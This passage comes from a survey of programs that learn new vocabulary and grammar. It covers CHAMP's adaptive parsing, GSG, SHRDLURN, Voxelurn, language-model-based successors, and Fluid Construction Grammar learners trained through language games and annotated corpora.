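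Camille is the main exception. Hastings and Lytinen removed all the verbs from the lexicon and tested Camille on 50 random sentences from the terrorism reports, which averaged 23 words. It found the right meaning for 8 of 15 verbs (53%) after seeing each fewer than three times on average. In another domain, where sentences had about four words, it scored 71% because the parser made fewer mistakes.

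Wiemer-Hastings and colleagues later reported 42% recall and 19% precision for Camille on 50 sentences with 17 verbs. Camille could propose several meanings for a verb, and a guess counted as right if one of them was correct. Precision was the number of right guesses divided by the number of meanings proposed. Together, the figures imply that Camille proposed a little over two meanings per guess.

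Fourteen people tried to guess the missing verb in the same kind of sentence, such as *A mercenary group ____ an interior ministry worker*. They got about as many right as Camille, with better precision because they rarely offered more than one answer. They also had the advantage of already knowing the verbs they were choosing from. So even a fluent reader often cannot identify a verb from a single sentence, and much of Camille's low score probably comes from the sentences rather than the program.

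More sentences can make up for this. Liu and Soo's *A Corpus-Based Learning Technique for Building A Self-Extensible Parser* (1994) describes a parser with 22 grammar rules that proposed new rules or dictionary entries whenever it failed. It parsed 80 of 165 sentences and made an average of 3.67 proposals per sentence for 55 of the other 85. For *Lead is a soft metal that serves many purposes in home*, it made six proposals, including the missing rule for relative clauses. The program then tried other sentences containing *that*, taken from the *Wall Street Journal*. Many had too many unknown words to produce a proposal, but one about *an agency that covets its independence* produced only the relative clause rule, which the program accepted. The paper gives no other example of choosing among proposals, so it does not show how often the choice would be right.

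All of these programs also depended on knowledge that people had entered by hand. FOULUP could not have learned *embankment* without the accident script, and POLITICS needed rules about what communist countries want. Granger considered this NOMAD's most important drawback. To add a word properly, an engineer had to write a routine for it, which could introduce errors into code that already worked. Neural language models get most of their background knowledge from text instead.

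Hand-built knowledge also limits what a program can learn. Camille could attach a new word only to a meaning already in its hierarchy, so it could learn that *frooble* means robbery, but it couldn't learn a word for a kind of crime its designers had left out. *A Computational Theory of Vocabulary*, a chapter that grew out of a 1997 paper by Ehrlich and Rapaport, describes a system that builds a definition from context without fitting it into a ready-made scheme. This is closer to what a reader needs when a word names a new kind of thing, such as *microdrama*.

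## Interfaces that learn each user's way of speaking

Unlike a program that reads news stories, a program that takes typed commands can ask what a word means, because the person who used it is at the keyboard waiting for a result. RINA had a dedicated teacher, but few people want to teach their computer English. Later systems learned from people as they did other tasks, such as rescheduling a meeting or building a tower out of blocks.

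### CHAMP and its four kinds of deviation

In the late 1980s Jill Fain Lehman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built CHAMP, which kept a calendar and took instructions in typed English. Designers of such interfaces normally wrote one grammar for everybody. In *Supporting Linguistic Consistency and Idiosyncracy with an Adaptive Interface Design*, Lehman argues that a shared grammar lacks some of each user's phrases and makes users wait while the parser considers phrases that only other people use. CHAMP gave each user their own grammar, which started from a small kernel and grew with the commands they typed. Lehman called the method adaptive parsing.

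CHAMP treats a command that doesn't fit the grammar as a known form with errors, which Lehman calls deviations. A deviation can be extra text (an insertion), missing text (a deletion), one piece of text in place of another (a substitution) or text in the wrong order (a transposition).

Take *Change June 19 class to room 5409*, which one of her users typed in her last session. To keep the steps short, suppose that the grammar has only one pattern for changing rooms: *change*, an event, *on*, a date, *to*, a place. It fits *Change class on June 19 to room 5409*. CHAMP would then work as follows:

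1. It tries to parse the command with no deviations. This fails, because the pattern needs an event after *change* and the command has a date.
2. It allows one deviation. Moving the date gives *Change class June 19 to room 5409*, which still has no *on*. Supplying *on* leaves the date in the wrong place.
3. It allows two deviations. A transposition and a deletion together turn the known pattern into the command, so CHAMP has an explanation.
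4. It asks the user whether she wants to move the June 19 class to room 5409.
5. If she says yes, it adds a pattern to her grammar (*change*, a date, an event, *to*, a place) and updates the calendar.

The new pattern has slots for the date, event and place, so it also covers *Change June 6 seminar to room 7220*. If CHAMP can't explain an input with at most two deviations, it asks the user to try again. But because it counts deviations from the user's current grammar, that grammar can move far from the kernel in small steps. For example, *June 6 seminar to room 7220*, which has no verb, is three deviations from the original pattern but only one from the new one.

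A full grammar has many patterns, so a command often has several explanations with equally few deviations. CHAMP groups together the explanations that would change the calendar in the same way, as Johnson explains in *Adaptive Parsing* (1992), a review of Lehman's book. CHAMP asks the user about the calendar, so the user doesn't need to know any grammar.

### Nine sessions with a calendar

Lehman tested the idea on secretaries and executive assistants who had never used such an interface. Each kept a calendar for an imaginary professor. Pictures showed them the changes to make, so that the instructions would not suggest any wording. Six used an interface that learned, each for nine sessions of ten to twelve tasks. For four of the six, a hidden human operator followed the learning procedure by hand, while the other two used CHAMP itself.

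If people kept inventing new phrasings, their grammars would grow without end and the parser would slow down. Lehman therefore calculated, for each session, how many constructions were added per command that the system could interpret. This rate fell for all six users. Late in the experiment she told them to work quickly. Their commands became terser, and the rate rose briefly before falling again.

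The users settled on very different styles. In her ninth session, User 1 typed *move 1:30 PM class on June 23 to room 5409*. User 3, who was polite and wordy, typed *Class 15-731 will be held in Room 5409 instead of 7220 on June 23rd*. At the end, User 2's grammar could parse 88% of all the sentences she had typed but only 11% of User 3's, the lowest share for any pair. In the other comparisons, one user's grammar could parse between 14% and 59% of another's sentences.

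The 88% figure is partly guaranteed, because CHAMP's method built the grammar from those same sentences. The falling rate of new constructions is better evidence that a grammar suited what its user would type next.

Lehman also merged the final grammars into one to measure the drawbacks of a shared interface. For the four users with the hidden operator, the merged grammar needed about 2.6 to 3.6 times as much searching per sentence and produced about five times as many interpretations, but it could parse ten more sentences out of more than 500. Merging affected the two CHAMP users much less, and for one of them the number of interpretations did not change.

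Two more secretaries served as controls. Their grammar never changed, though the system still accepted commands with up to two deviations. User 6 did well over three sessions, mainly because her terse style was already close to the kernel. User 8 completed 44% of her tasks in five sessions, while everyone else averaged 98%. In one 31-minute session she produced only one interpretable sentence. When the operator told her which parts of a command were understandable, she typed exactly those parts with nothing connecting them. Her case shows that some people cannot easily adapt to a fixed grammar, but two controls are too few to estimate how many.

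### Who adapted to whom

Johnson's review praised the design but said that the improvement over the unchanged kernel was "not strong". The two researchers argued about this in the journal's *Letters to the Editor* (Lehman and Johnson, 1993). Lehman pointed out that the kernel accepted 7% to 24% of users' commands on its own and 81% to 91% with adaptation.

Johnson answered that the users had learned too. Her main evidence was User 10, whose commands at first differed greatly from the kernel. By the end of her third session, User 10 said she found it more natural to use a form she expected the system to understand than one she preferred. She also gained more than any other user, with almost eight times as many accepted sentences and hardly any increase in search. Johnson therefore thought that a program's learning should be judged by whether it could tell which sentences deserved a new rule,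 rather than by how many sentences it accepted.

Lehman replied that her method does depend on users adapting, but only in one easy way, by reusing what worked before. With a fixed interface, users have to discover which part of English its designer chose, something User 8 could not do. If the users had done all the adapting, they would have had to guess the rules that CHAMP had just formed and then change their English to match. Only User 10 showed any sign of trying this, and she wasn't especially good at it.

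Lehman has the stronger argument. The kernel could parse at most a quarter of the sentences, so most of the accepted ones depended on rules that the system had learned. Still, the gap between 7–24% and 81–91% overstates the benefit of adaptation. The people who typed those commands knew that their interface would learn. With a fixed one, people would have typed different commands, as User 6 might have done if she had needed to.

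Johnson's review also pointed out that CHAMP could not withdraw a bad rule and that its users could not share what they had taught it. Later work took up both problems.

### Growing semantic grammars

*Growing Semantic Grammars* (Gavaldà and Waibel, 1998) extended Lehman's approach with a system called GSG. Its grammar used categories such as "suggest a time" instead of "verb phrase", so parsing a sentence gave its meaning directly. A developer wrote at least one way of expressing each idea in the domain, and users taught it the rest.

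Suppose the grammar has the rule *how about* + time and the user types *What about Tuesday afternoon?* GSG parses from right to left, matching the time and then *about*, so only *what* fails to fit the rule. It then asks the user whether the sentence means *How about Tuesday afternoon?* If the user agrees, GSG stores the new rule *what about* + time. It chooses the most general category that fits, so the rule is not restricted to days of the week.

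Gavaldà and Waibel compared a professional grammar writer with two students who had no training in linguistics or computer science. Each worked through the same 72 sentences about travel reservations. The grammar writer edited rules directly, while the students answered GSG's questions.

| Person | Minutes | New rules | Perfect parses | Bad parses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 15 | 8 | 55% to 76% | 27% to 14% |
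| Student 1 | 30 | 8 | 58% to 65% | 23% to 12% |
| Student 2 | 35 | 17 | 42% to 49% | 42% to 23% |

The students and the expert each cut the share of bad parses by almost half, but the students gained far fewer perfect parses. The paper does not test the new rules on other sentences. About 60% of the attempts to teach GSG succeeded, after three questions on average. Failed attempts took about six questions, and most ended with a paraphrase that GSG could not use either.

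Gavaldà's *Epiphenomenal Grammar Acquisition with GSG* gives a longer example from an e-mail program. The user typed *retrieve all messages from bob that were sent after christmas*, and the grammar had no entry for *retrieve*, *bob* or *christmas*. GSG offered to send, reply to or read mail, then to move or list it, and the user chose listing. It asked whether *from bob* named a folder or a sender. For *christmas* it suggested yesterday, tomorrow and today, because the grammar allowed those words after *after*. The user ignored all three and typed *by christmas i'm referring to december twenty fifth*. GSG never asked about *retrieve*, because the verb's role was clear enough once it had the overall meaning. It handled the next command, *retrieve last email to mary before christmas*, without asking a question.

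Before storing a rule, this version of GSG also checked whether the rule would make the grammar ambiguous or disrupt the analyses of earlier sentences. If so, GSG could discard it.

### SHRDLURN: starting with no language at all

CHAMP and GSG began with a kernel of English. *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) describes a game, SHRDLURN, that begins without one. The game, named in homage to the blocks program Terry Winograd described in 1972, shows the player stacks of coloured blocks and a goal arrangement. The player types a command in any language. The computer doesn't know the goal and at first understands no words, so it returns a list of possible results. The player scrolls down to the right one, picks it and continues from there.

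The computer does have a fixed set of actions, which add or remove blocks on stacks picked out by colour or position. It scores each action z for a command x by adding up learned weights. Each weight belongs to a pairing of words from the command with a piece of the action, such as the word *red* with the colour red. The scores become probabilities:

p(z | x) = e^score(x, z) / (the sum of e^score(x, z′) over all candidate actions z′)

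The player picks a result y, which several actions may produce. If the leftmost stack is also the only red one, for example, removing a block from "the leftmost stack" gives the same result as removing one from "the red stack". The program therefore adds up the probabilities of all the actions that lead to y and changes the weights by one small step to increase the logarithm of this sum. It also applies a small penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.

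After one example of *remove red*, the program links the word *remove* to the colour red, so it responds to *remove cyan* by removing red blocks. A child would probably reason that red already has a word, so *cyan* must mean something else. Wang and colleagues added a similar step. In their illustration, the basic model gives the action "remove red blocks" a probability of 0.8 after *remove red* and 0.6 after *remove cyan*. For "remove cyan blocks", the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. The added step estimates how likely a sensible speaker would be to choose each command for a given action. The probability of choosing *remove cyan* is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, for removing red and 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, for removing cyan. These figures are then rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible actions, including others not listed here, add up to 1. As a result, *remove cyan* means removing cyan with probability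 0.38 and removing red with probability 0.24.

A hundred people recruited online finished the game, typing 10,223 commands. For the ten best players, the step raised the share of commands for which the computer's first choice was right from 48.6% to 52.8%. Across all hundred, the share rose from 33.3% to 33.8%. The step assumes a consistent speaker, and it could lower accuracy for players who kept changing their wording.

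Twenty-two players never taught the computer a language. They typed single letters or phrases like *how are you* and scrolled to the right result. This was possible because the right result was always among the first 125. The others taught the computer English, Polish or codes of their own. Three of them left out the spaces between words. The program relied on spaces to find words, so it treated *orangeonorangerightmost* as one unknown word, and the player had to scroll a lot.

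SHRDLURN also gives direct evidence on the question that divided Lehman and Johnson, because many players changed their language, for example from *Remove the red ones* to *Remove red*. One player used *the* in all of the first 20 commands and in none of the last 75. Wang and colleagues found that the successful players tended to be consistent and concise, which suited the program's way of learning. People also adapt to one another in conversation, but the program could learn only what its features allowed, so the players had to make most of the adjustments.

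### Voxelurn: teaching by definition

Choosing from a list works only if the list is short. If each of the 36 cells in a small box can hold a block of any of ten colours, there are 10^36 possible results. In *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) therefore let users say what they meant instead. In their system, Voxelurn, users build three-dimensional structures out of small cubes. They start with a precise programming language of fewer than 100 rules, with commands such as *repeat 3 [add red top]* and *select has color red*.

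When Voxelurn cannot parse a command, or the user rejects every reading it offers, it prompts the user to define the command in terms it can already parse. Definitions can build on one another. One user defined *add palm tree* using *brown trunk height 3*, which was defined as *add brown top 3 times*, which was defined as *repeat 3 [add brown top]*. Users can also carry out a series of steps and then name it. Because users can define a phrase after rejecting its existing readings, Voxelurn can learn new senses for phrases it already parses.

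Voxelurn generalizes each definition. Suppose a user defines *add red top times 3* as *repeat 3 [add red top]*:

1. The program parses the definition completely and the new phrase as far as it can. It recognizes *red*, *top*, *3* and *add red top*.
2. It marks the parts of the new phrase whose meanings also occur in the definition.
3. It replaces these parts with categories. Replacing the colour, direction and number gives the rule that *add* COLOUR DIRECTION *times* NUMBER means *repeat* NUMBER *[add* COLOUR DIRECTION*]*. The user can now type *add blue left times 5*.
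4. Replacing a larger part gives a bolder rule, that ACTION *times* NUMBER means *repeat* NUMBER *[*ACTION*]*. This also covers *move left times 4*.

Larger replacements are sometimes wrong. If *add red left and here* means *add red left; add red*, replacing the whole of *add red left* with ACTION would leave the second *add red* fixed. *Add blue left and here* would then add a blue block and a red one. So the program makes two rules. The first is cautious and replaces only colours, numbers and directions. The second uses whichever set of replacements scores highest at the time. When users reject what a rule produces, its score goes down, so a similar definition may later lead to a different rule.

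The program learned its scores in almost the same way as SHRDLURN, but its weights attached to grammar rules. Some weights also depended on who wrote the rule and who was typing, which was necessary because all the users shared one grammar. If one person's definitions suited another's habits, the program learned to prefer them for that person.

Seventy online workers passed a test that made them learn some of the core language, and 42 of them then built whatever they liked. Over three days they produced 230 structures and 2,495 definitions, from which Voxelurn derived 2,817 rules. Of all accepted commands, 72.9% used language that users had taught the system rather than the core language alone, and the share rose to 85.9% for the last 10,000.

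These figures show that people chose to use what they and others had taught. They are weaker evidence that the language became natural, since the new forms included symbols such as *l* and *<* for *select left* as well as phrases such as *add green monster*. Users also had an incentive to write definitions, because the researchers paid bonuses to those whose definitions others used most. Users accepted a result for about 57% of the roughly 64,000 commands they tried.

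Sharing also made commands more ambiguous. The average command had one parse at the start and 8.73 over the whole experiment. The designers had to forbid users from redefining the core language, because otherwise *red* could come to mean many colours and the confusion could spread. Some rules also generalized badly. For example, the program failed to work out which numbers in *3 tall 9 wide white tower centered here* matched which numbers in the definition.

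### What this kind of learning needs

A calendar can be changed in only a few ways, and Johnson pointed out that this made it much easier for CHAMP to group explanations by their effect. In a wider domain, a command with two deviations could mean far more things, and the user would have to answer more questions. Voxelurn avoids this by asking for a definition, but someone has to know the core language, at least at first.

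Users can create new concepts only out of actions the program already has. A green monster is possible because it consists of blocks, but an e-mail program with no translation feature can't learn *translate this message*. Gavaldà called this the hardest problem GSG faced. GSG tried to learn from every sentence it could not parse, and had trouble recognizing requests that the application could not carry out. When it missed one, it asked the user a series of questions that had no right answer.

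People also have to be willing to teach. In *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang, 2020), online workers directed a simulated household robot. If the robot didn't understand *wash the coffee mug*, the user did the job with simpler commands, then marked which of them made up the washing. The program stored *wash* followed by an object as a new command, so *wash the tomato* would work next time. Users finished long tasks, but not short ones, faster than with an ordinary neural parser. Persuading them to trust the system enough to teach it high-level commands remained difficult.

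Karamcheti and colleagues also tried to fix a weakness of grammar rules. A parser with a rule for *wash the coffee mug* may still fail on *clean the mug*. Their program used a neural network to turn each command into a list of numbers and looked for the closest command it had stored. If none was close enough, it replied that it didn't understand. They set the cut-off so that about 90% of the answers above it were right on a small test set. An ordinary neural parser trained on the same 44 starting examples had no cut-off and responded to *wash the coffee mug* by trying to open the mug.

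Nobody has shown that any of these systems keeps working over long periods. Lehman asked whether her results would hold over nine months instead of nine sessions. Voxelurn's experiment lasted three days, and each of Karamcheti's users completed five tasks.

### Successors built on language models

Large language models have removed much of the need for users to teach an interface their wording, since the models handle *clean the mug* as easily as *wash the mug*. *Talking-to-Build* (2025) describes an interface for the building game Minecraft in which a player could ask for a Dutch flag without defining it first, as Voxelurn would have required. But when a player asked for a puppy robot, which the game doesn't have, the interface offered something similar. Players may like this, but an interface that substitutes the nearest thing it can do gives users less reason to explain what they meant.

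Other successors still learn from their users, though mostly procedures instead of phrases. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes one of them, VAL, as using language models to turn a conversation into a hierarchy of steps that people can edit. This is similar to teaching a system by definition, but without the core language.

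*SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) also drops the teaching. It turns requests into programs for a simulated care robot that starts with five basic functions, such as moving to an object and grasping it. One language model writes the program, and a second checks whether it does what the user asked. If it doesn't, the first tries again, up to five times. After each accepted program, an algorithm searches all accepted programs for repeated sequences of steps and turns them into new skills. A language model then names and describes each skill using the user's own requests. In tests and in a study with 12 people who had little or no programming experience, the combination of checking and learned skills raised success rates and reduced users' effort. The checking loop produced the largest improvement when the researchers tested the parts separately.

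SkillComposer uses recurrence to identify what is worth keeping, so a user never has to stop and define it. CHAMP added a rule only after the user had confirmed what she meant, but in SkillComposer the second language model decides which programs to accept. If that model misreads a request in the same way as the model that wrote the program, the mistake goes into the collection from which the system learns its skills.

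## Grammars that grow through communication: Fluid Construction Grammar

Each CHAMP user ended up with a different grammar, but all of them grew from a kernel of English that Lehman had written. The Belgian computer scientist Luc Steels and his colleagues wanted programs to start with no grammar and build one by communicating. Since 2004 they have developed Fluid Construction Grammar, a software framework for writing, running and learning such grammars.

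The framework stores everything a speaker knows about a language as constructions, with no separate lexicon. People build up their constructions through conversation, so each person's stock is slightly different and keeps changing. *PyFCG* (Van Eecke and Beuls, 2025) describes how the software follows this view by requiring every grammar to belong to one simulated speaker, or agent.

An agent uses the same constructions to understand and to speak. To understand an utterance, it finds constructions whose forms match and combines their meanings. To speak, it finds constructions whose meanings match what it has to express and combines their forms. When this fails, the agent adds or changes constructions. Even a successful exchange changes how strongly it prefers the constructions it used.

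### One language game

Steels teaches agents through language games, short scripted exchanges in which two agents share a scene and one has to communicate something to the other. In *Language Acquisition through Intention Reading and Pattern Finding*, Nevens, Doumen and colleagues (2022) used a game between a tutor with a grammar for every question in the experiment and a learner with no grammar. The scenes came from CLEVR, a public dataset of images of cubes, spheres and cylinders with English questions about them. The agents received each scene as a list of objects with their size, colour, material and shape, so they did not have to recognise objects in the images.

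The learner started with concepts such as "red" and "cube" but no words for them. It also had six basic operations: get the objects in the scene, keep those with a certain property, check that only one is left, report a property of an object, count a set, and check whether a set has anything in it. A game in which the tutor speaks goes like this:

1. Both agents receive a scene. Suppose it contains a large red rubber cube and two small blue metal spheres.
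2. The tutor picks an answer, say "rubber", and produces a question that has this answer, such as *What is the cube made of?*
3. The learner looks for constructions that match the question. It has none, so it gives a blank answer and the game fails.
4. The tutor reveals that the answer was "rubber".
5. The learner combines its basic operations until it finds a query that gives "rubber" in this scene.
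6. It stores the whole question, paired with this query, as a new construction.

In other games the learner asks and the tutor answers.

The learner has to guess in step 5, because many queries give the right answer. "Find the cube and report its material" gives "rubber", and so does the same query for "the red thing" or "the large thing". As with Quine's *gavagai*, nothing in this scene shows which meaning is right.

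### How scores correct a wrong guess

Each construction has a score between 0 and 1, and a new one starts at 0.5. If a game succeeds, the constructions that the agent used gain 0.1, and other constructions that could have done the same job lose 0.1. If a game fails, the constructions it used lose 0.4. The agent deletes any construction whose score reaches 0. When several constructions match, it uses the one with the highest score.

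Suppose the learner guessed that *What is the cube made of?* means "find the red thing and report its material". The tutor then asks the same question about two other scenes:

| Game | Scene | What happens | Score of "red thing" | Score of "cube" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red rubber cube, two blue metal spheres | The learner has no construction and stores its guess | 0.5 | none yet |
| 2 | Red metal sphere, green rubber cube | The learner answers "metal", which is wrong, and stores a new guess | 0.1 | 0.5 |
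| 3 | Blue metal cube, red rubber cylinder | The learner uses the higher-scoring construction and correctly answers "metal" | 0 (deleted) | 0.6 |

The learner was lucky in game 2, because "find the green thing" would also have given "rubber" there. If the second scene had contained another red cube, the wrong construction would have succeeded and risen to 0.6. A wrong guess can survive until the learner meets a question and scene in which it fails.

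Zernik and Dyer had thought that RINA needed numerical strengths of this kind, since one strange sentence could spoil a good entry. With these scores, a construction at 1.0 survives two failures in a row, falling to 0.6 and then 0.2, and disappears only at the third. Nevens and colleagues report that the exact amounts do not affect the overall course of learning, as long as success raises scores and failure lowers them. But their tutor, unlike a person, never made a mistake. With a penalty of 0.4, three muddled exchanges in a row would delete a word that the agent had used correctly for years.

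### From two questions to a pattern

A construction for a whole question only handles that exact question. To get further, the learner has to compare utterances and work out which parts of the wording go with which parts of the meaning. Take these two questions, with their meanings as steps:

- *How many rubber spheres are there?* Get the scene, keep the spheres, keep the rubber ones, count them.
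- *How many rubber cubes are there?* Get the scene, keep the cubes, keep the rubber ones, count them.

Anti-unification, an operation from logic programming, finds the most specific pattern that covers two structures. It keeps whatever they share and puts a variable where they differ. Here it gives the form *How many rubber X are there?* with the meaning "get the scene, keep the things that are X, keep the rubber ones, count them". The pattern *How many Y X are there?* would also cover both questions, but it would lose the fact that both were about rubber. The leftover parts become two more constructions, which pair *spheres* and *cubes* with their shapes. The learner also records links showing that each word has filled the slot X.

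In *Usage-based learning of grammatical categories*, Steels, Van Eecke and Beuls (2018) follow anti-unification with pro-unification, which narrows the new pattern again to fit the current situation, so that it does not become too general. Nevens and colleagues use a simpler comparison, in which the learner generalises over two stored questions only when they differ in one word and one part of the meaning. Both methods would give the same result for the questions about rubber objects.

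The links take the place of grammatical categories such as "noun", which the learner is never given. *Spheres* and *cubes* belong together because they fill the same slots, and a word that appears in a new slot gets another link. The same comparison can also turn an idiom into a more general pattern. Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues (2024), in *Construction Grammar and Language Models*, describe how Fluid Construction Grammar can extend *not the sharpest tool in the box* to *not the crunchiest chip in the bag* through the pattern *not the X-est Y in the Z*.

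When a question doesn't fit the grammar, the learner should change as little as possible. Doumen, Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Modelling constructivist language acquisition through syntactico-semantic pattern finding*, set out the order in which their learner tries the possible repairs. In simplified form:

| New question | What the learner already has | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| *How many things are there?* | The pattern and the word *things*, but no link between them | A link |
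| *What is the size of the green block?* | *What is the size of the X block?* | The word *green* and a link |
| *How many rubber cubes are there?* | The whole question about rubber spheres | A pattern, two words and two links |
| *There is a big red cube; what is its material?* | The words *big*, *red*, *cube* and *material* | A pattern with four slots, and links |
| Anything else | Nothing close enough | The whole question |

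The question about the green block is the closest example here to meeting *florped*. Everything else in the question matches, so *green* must account for the remaining meaning. In this study the learner received the full meaning of every question, so the remaining part was easy to find. In the language game it has to guess the meaning, but the known pattern supplies most of the query and greatly reduces the search. Nevens and colleagues did not test questions with two unknown words in a known pattern, where the learner would also have to work out which word went with which part of the meaning.

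### Results in small worlds

When given the questions' meanings, Doumen and colleagues' learner handled more than 90% of new questions after seeing 500 and 99.6% after 2,000. After 47,134 questions, it had about 100 constructions, which were enough to understand and produce all 10,044 test questions.

Nevens and colleagues' learner had to work out the meanings itself. Its success rate was 78% after 5,000 games and 98% after 10,000, but it did not settle at 100% until after 200,000, because few scenes could expose its remaining wrong guesses. The number of constructions peaked at an average of 1,048 and fell to 149 by the end, as general patterns, which match more questions and so are rewarded more often, replaced narrow ones. The two studies measure success slightly differently, but they suggest that having to guess the meanings made learning several times slower.

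These worlds are very small. A computer generated the questions, which need at most 35 word constructions besides the patterns, and both studies left out questions about comparisons, spatial relations and logical combinations such as *either red or green*. The learner had its concepts from the start, so it could discover that *red* means red but could not learn a word for a colour it had no concept of. (In a separate 2020 study, Nevens and colleagues had agents form such concepts from their own observations.) Nevens and colleagues describe the grammar as open-ended and able to adapt when the task or surroundings change. The scoring rule makes that plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the tutor's language stayed the same through all 250,000 games.

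Steels and colleagues removed the tutor and had ten agents without a grammar describe coloured shapes to one another. The agents needed a grammar because a listener who hears *big brown red small left-of triangle square* doesn't know which words describe the same object, and there are 877 ways to divide seven words into groups. Before speaking, an agent therefore parsed its own utterance as a listener would. If the result was ambiguous, the agent made a new construction, for instance one that puts two words for the same object side by side. Another agent might already have settled on the opposite word order, and the choice between *red triangle* and *triangle red* then depended on the scores.

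After about 100 games each, the agents always understood one another, and they came to choose the same wording. Words for colour, size and shape ended up in separate grammatical categories, although the agents did not use these distinctions when they formed the categories. This shows that a grammar can spread through a group with nobody in charge, at least when everybody shares the same scene and the same four sizes.

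Beuls and Van Eecke (2024) argue in *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* that knowledge gained in this way differs fundamentally from what large language models learn, and that learning this way is a promising route to more human-like language processing. Their argument is somewhat convincing, because the agents learn what an utterance is for as well as which words go together. But nobody has yet taken this approach beyond small worlds.

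In *The Computational Learning of Construction Grammars*, Doumen, Schmalz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 31 programs that learn constructions and found that most do well in one or two respects and badly in the others. The programs that cover ordinary text extract recurring patterns but cannot turn a sentence into a meaning. Those that can are limited to a single phenomenon, artificial data or a small collection of children's speech. Writing constructions by hand had not closed this gap either. According to Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, an English grammar that Remi van Trijp built in Fluid Construction Grammar had about 35,000 constructions for words but only 40 for grammar.

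### Three constructions from one sentence

*A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (Van Eecke and Beuls, 2026) describes the first grammar in this tradition with broad coverage. It is learned from sentences in which people have already marked who did what to whom, rather than through language games. The marking follows PropBank, which gives each verb a numbered list of senses and each sense a numbered list of roles. For example, *tell* meaning "pass along information" is tell.01, and its roles are the speaker, what the speaker says, and the hearer. *Tell* meaning "distinguish" is tell.02.

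One of the sentences is *Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories*. A separate program, the Berkeley Neural Parser, first divides it into phrases. The method then finds the phrase that fills each role and builds three constructions:

- The word construction recognises any form of the verb *tell* and marks it as naming an event. It leaves the sense open, because the next *tell* might mean "distinguish".
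- The pattern construction covers a subject, a verb and two noun phrases after the verb. It identifies the subject as the speaker, the noun phrase right after the verb as the hearer, and the last one as what the speaker says. It mentions no particular verb, and the roles have only numbers, so it can also serve for *give*.
- The sense construction adds the label tell.01 when a word and a pattern that both have links to it occur together.

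The method links the three constructions. When the grammar later processes *First, Moses told the people every command in the law*, the word construction matches *told*, the pattern assigns Moses, the people and the commands to their roles, and the sense construction labels the event. If another sentence needs an existing construction, the method reuses it, adds any new links and increases the counts. After the sentence *Let me give you an introduction*, for example, the pattern would also be linked to *give*.

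This method goes through the text once and counts, with no hearer, no failed exchanges and no scores that fall. It never compares two sentences to find a more general pattern, so two events share a pattern construction only if their structures match exactly.

### What the large grammar contains

Van Eecke and Beuls applied the method to 154,391 utterances from news, talk shows, telephone calls, blogs, emails and reviews. The result has 40,688 constructions. Their frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, and 48.4% of them occur only once. The share of hapaxes differs a good deal among the three kinds. The last column of this table applies the Good-Turing estimate (hapaxes divided by occurrences) to the published counts:

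| Kind of construction | Number | Share seen once | Chance that the next one is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 9,800 | 33% | 0.9% |
| Pattern | 22,568 | 61% | 3.7% |
| Sense | 8,320 | 31% | 0.7% |

By this estimate, the next event in a similar text is about four times as likely to need an unseen pattern as an unseen word. That is surprising if one thinks of grammar as a short list of rules and the lexicon as endless. The high ratio is partly due to the method. A pattern records the whole route through the sentence from the verb to each role, so passives, questions and relative clauses each get separate patterns. The parser's mistakes also produce patterns, so a pattern that occurs only once may be a rare but genuine construction or a parsing error, and the count includes both.

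To test the grammar, Van Eecke and Beuls set aside 1,000 random utterances, learned a new grammar from the other 153,391 and compared its analyses with the human annotation word by word. The F1 score was 76.25, with precision and recall almost equal, so about a quarter of what the grammar marked was wrong, and it missed about a quarter of what it should have marked. If a right verb with the wrong sense also counts as correct, the score rises to 79.96. They present these scores as a baseline, without any tuning or removal of unreliable constructions.

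That is a respectable result for a grammar that nobody wrote, but it depends on a great deal of human work. Annotators marked about 440,000 events with roles and with senses that other people had already defined. The grammar also cannot recover a role if the parser splits the sentence so that no single phrase corresponds to that role. Van Eecke and Beuls have applied the method only to English, and it suits languages that linguists usually analyse into phrases.

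The test is also weak evidence of how well the system handles new language. The 1,000 test utterances came from the same collections as the rest, and often presumably from the same broadcast or email exchange, so a word that was rare in English could easily appear in both the training and test data. Both collections date from 2013 or earlier. A better test would be to learn from older text and analyse later text, which contains new verbs and new uses of old ones.

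The grammar would probably find no event in the sentence *Venmo me ten dollars*. It has the right pattern, two noun phrases after the verb, which it has seen 650 times with *give*. But a pattern applies only to a word linked to it, and the grammar has almost certainly never seen *Venmo* as a verb. A person would use the pattern to understand the verb. Lara Verheyen and colleagues have worked on combining constructions with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used. This might let an unknown verb borrow links from a similar one, but the 2026 test used the grammar without embeddings.

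Another obstacle is that PropBank attaches every sense to a particular word. In *The teacher shouted the children into a queue*, the construction expresses that the children moved, since *shout* has no such meaning of its own. The annotation doesn't record this, so the grammar can't learn it. Researchers including Van Eecke and Beuls are working on annotation that records it.

### Reading and changing a construction

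In return, anyone can inspect the grammar and look up which senses occur with the pattern of *give me the soup*. They include "give" (650 times), "tell" (128), "show" (62) and "win" (once), but not "distinguish" or "explain". Most English speakers also find *explain me this* odd. Anyone can also use the grammar to find verbs that occur in similar patterns. The closest to *tell* are *ask*, *remind* and *teach*.

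A person can also change one construction and leave the rest as they are. In the *PyFCG* tutorial, an agent has six constructions, enough for the sentence *Firefighters cut the child free*. The user adds one that pairs the form *dog* with the concept of a dog and links it to the noun slot of the noun phrase construction. The agent then produces *Firefighters cut the dog free* when given a suitable meaning to express. The agent needs no retraining, and the user can delete the construction just as easily.

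Neural language models learn constructions too, and *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that even models with about 400 million parameters learn the meaning of some rare ones. But these models have no list of constructions that a person could read and correct. In the large grammar, a person could make the repair for *Venmo me ten dollars* by adding a word construction, a sense construction and three links, or by supplying a single annotated sentence from which the method could build them. They would still have to rerun the grammar on old sentences, because every new link gives it another way to choose the wrong pattern.

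## How neural language models read words and constructions they have not seen

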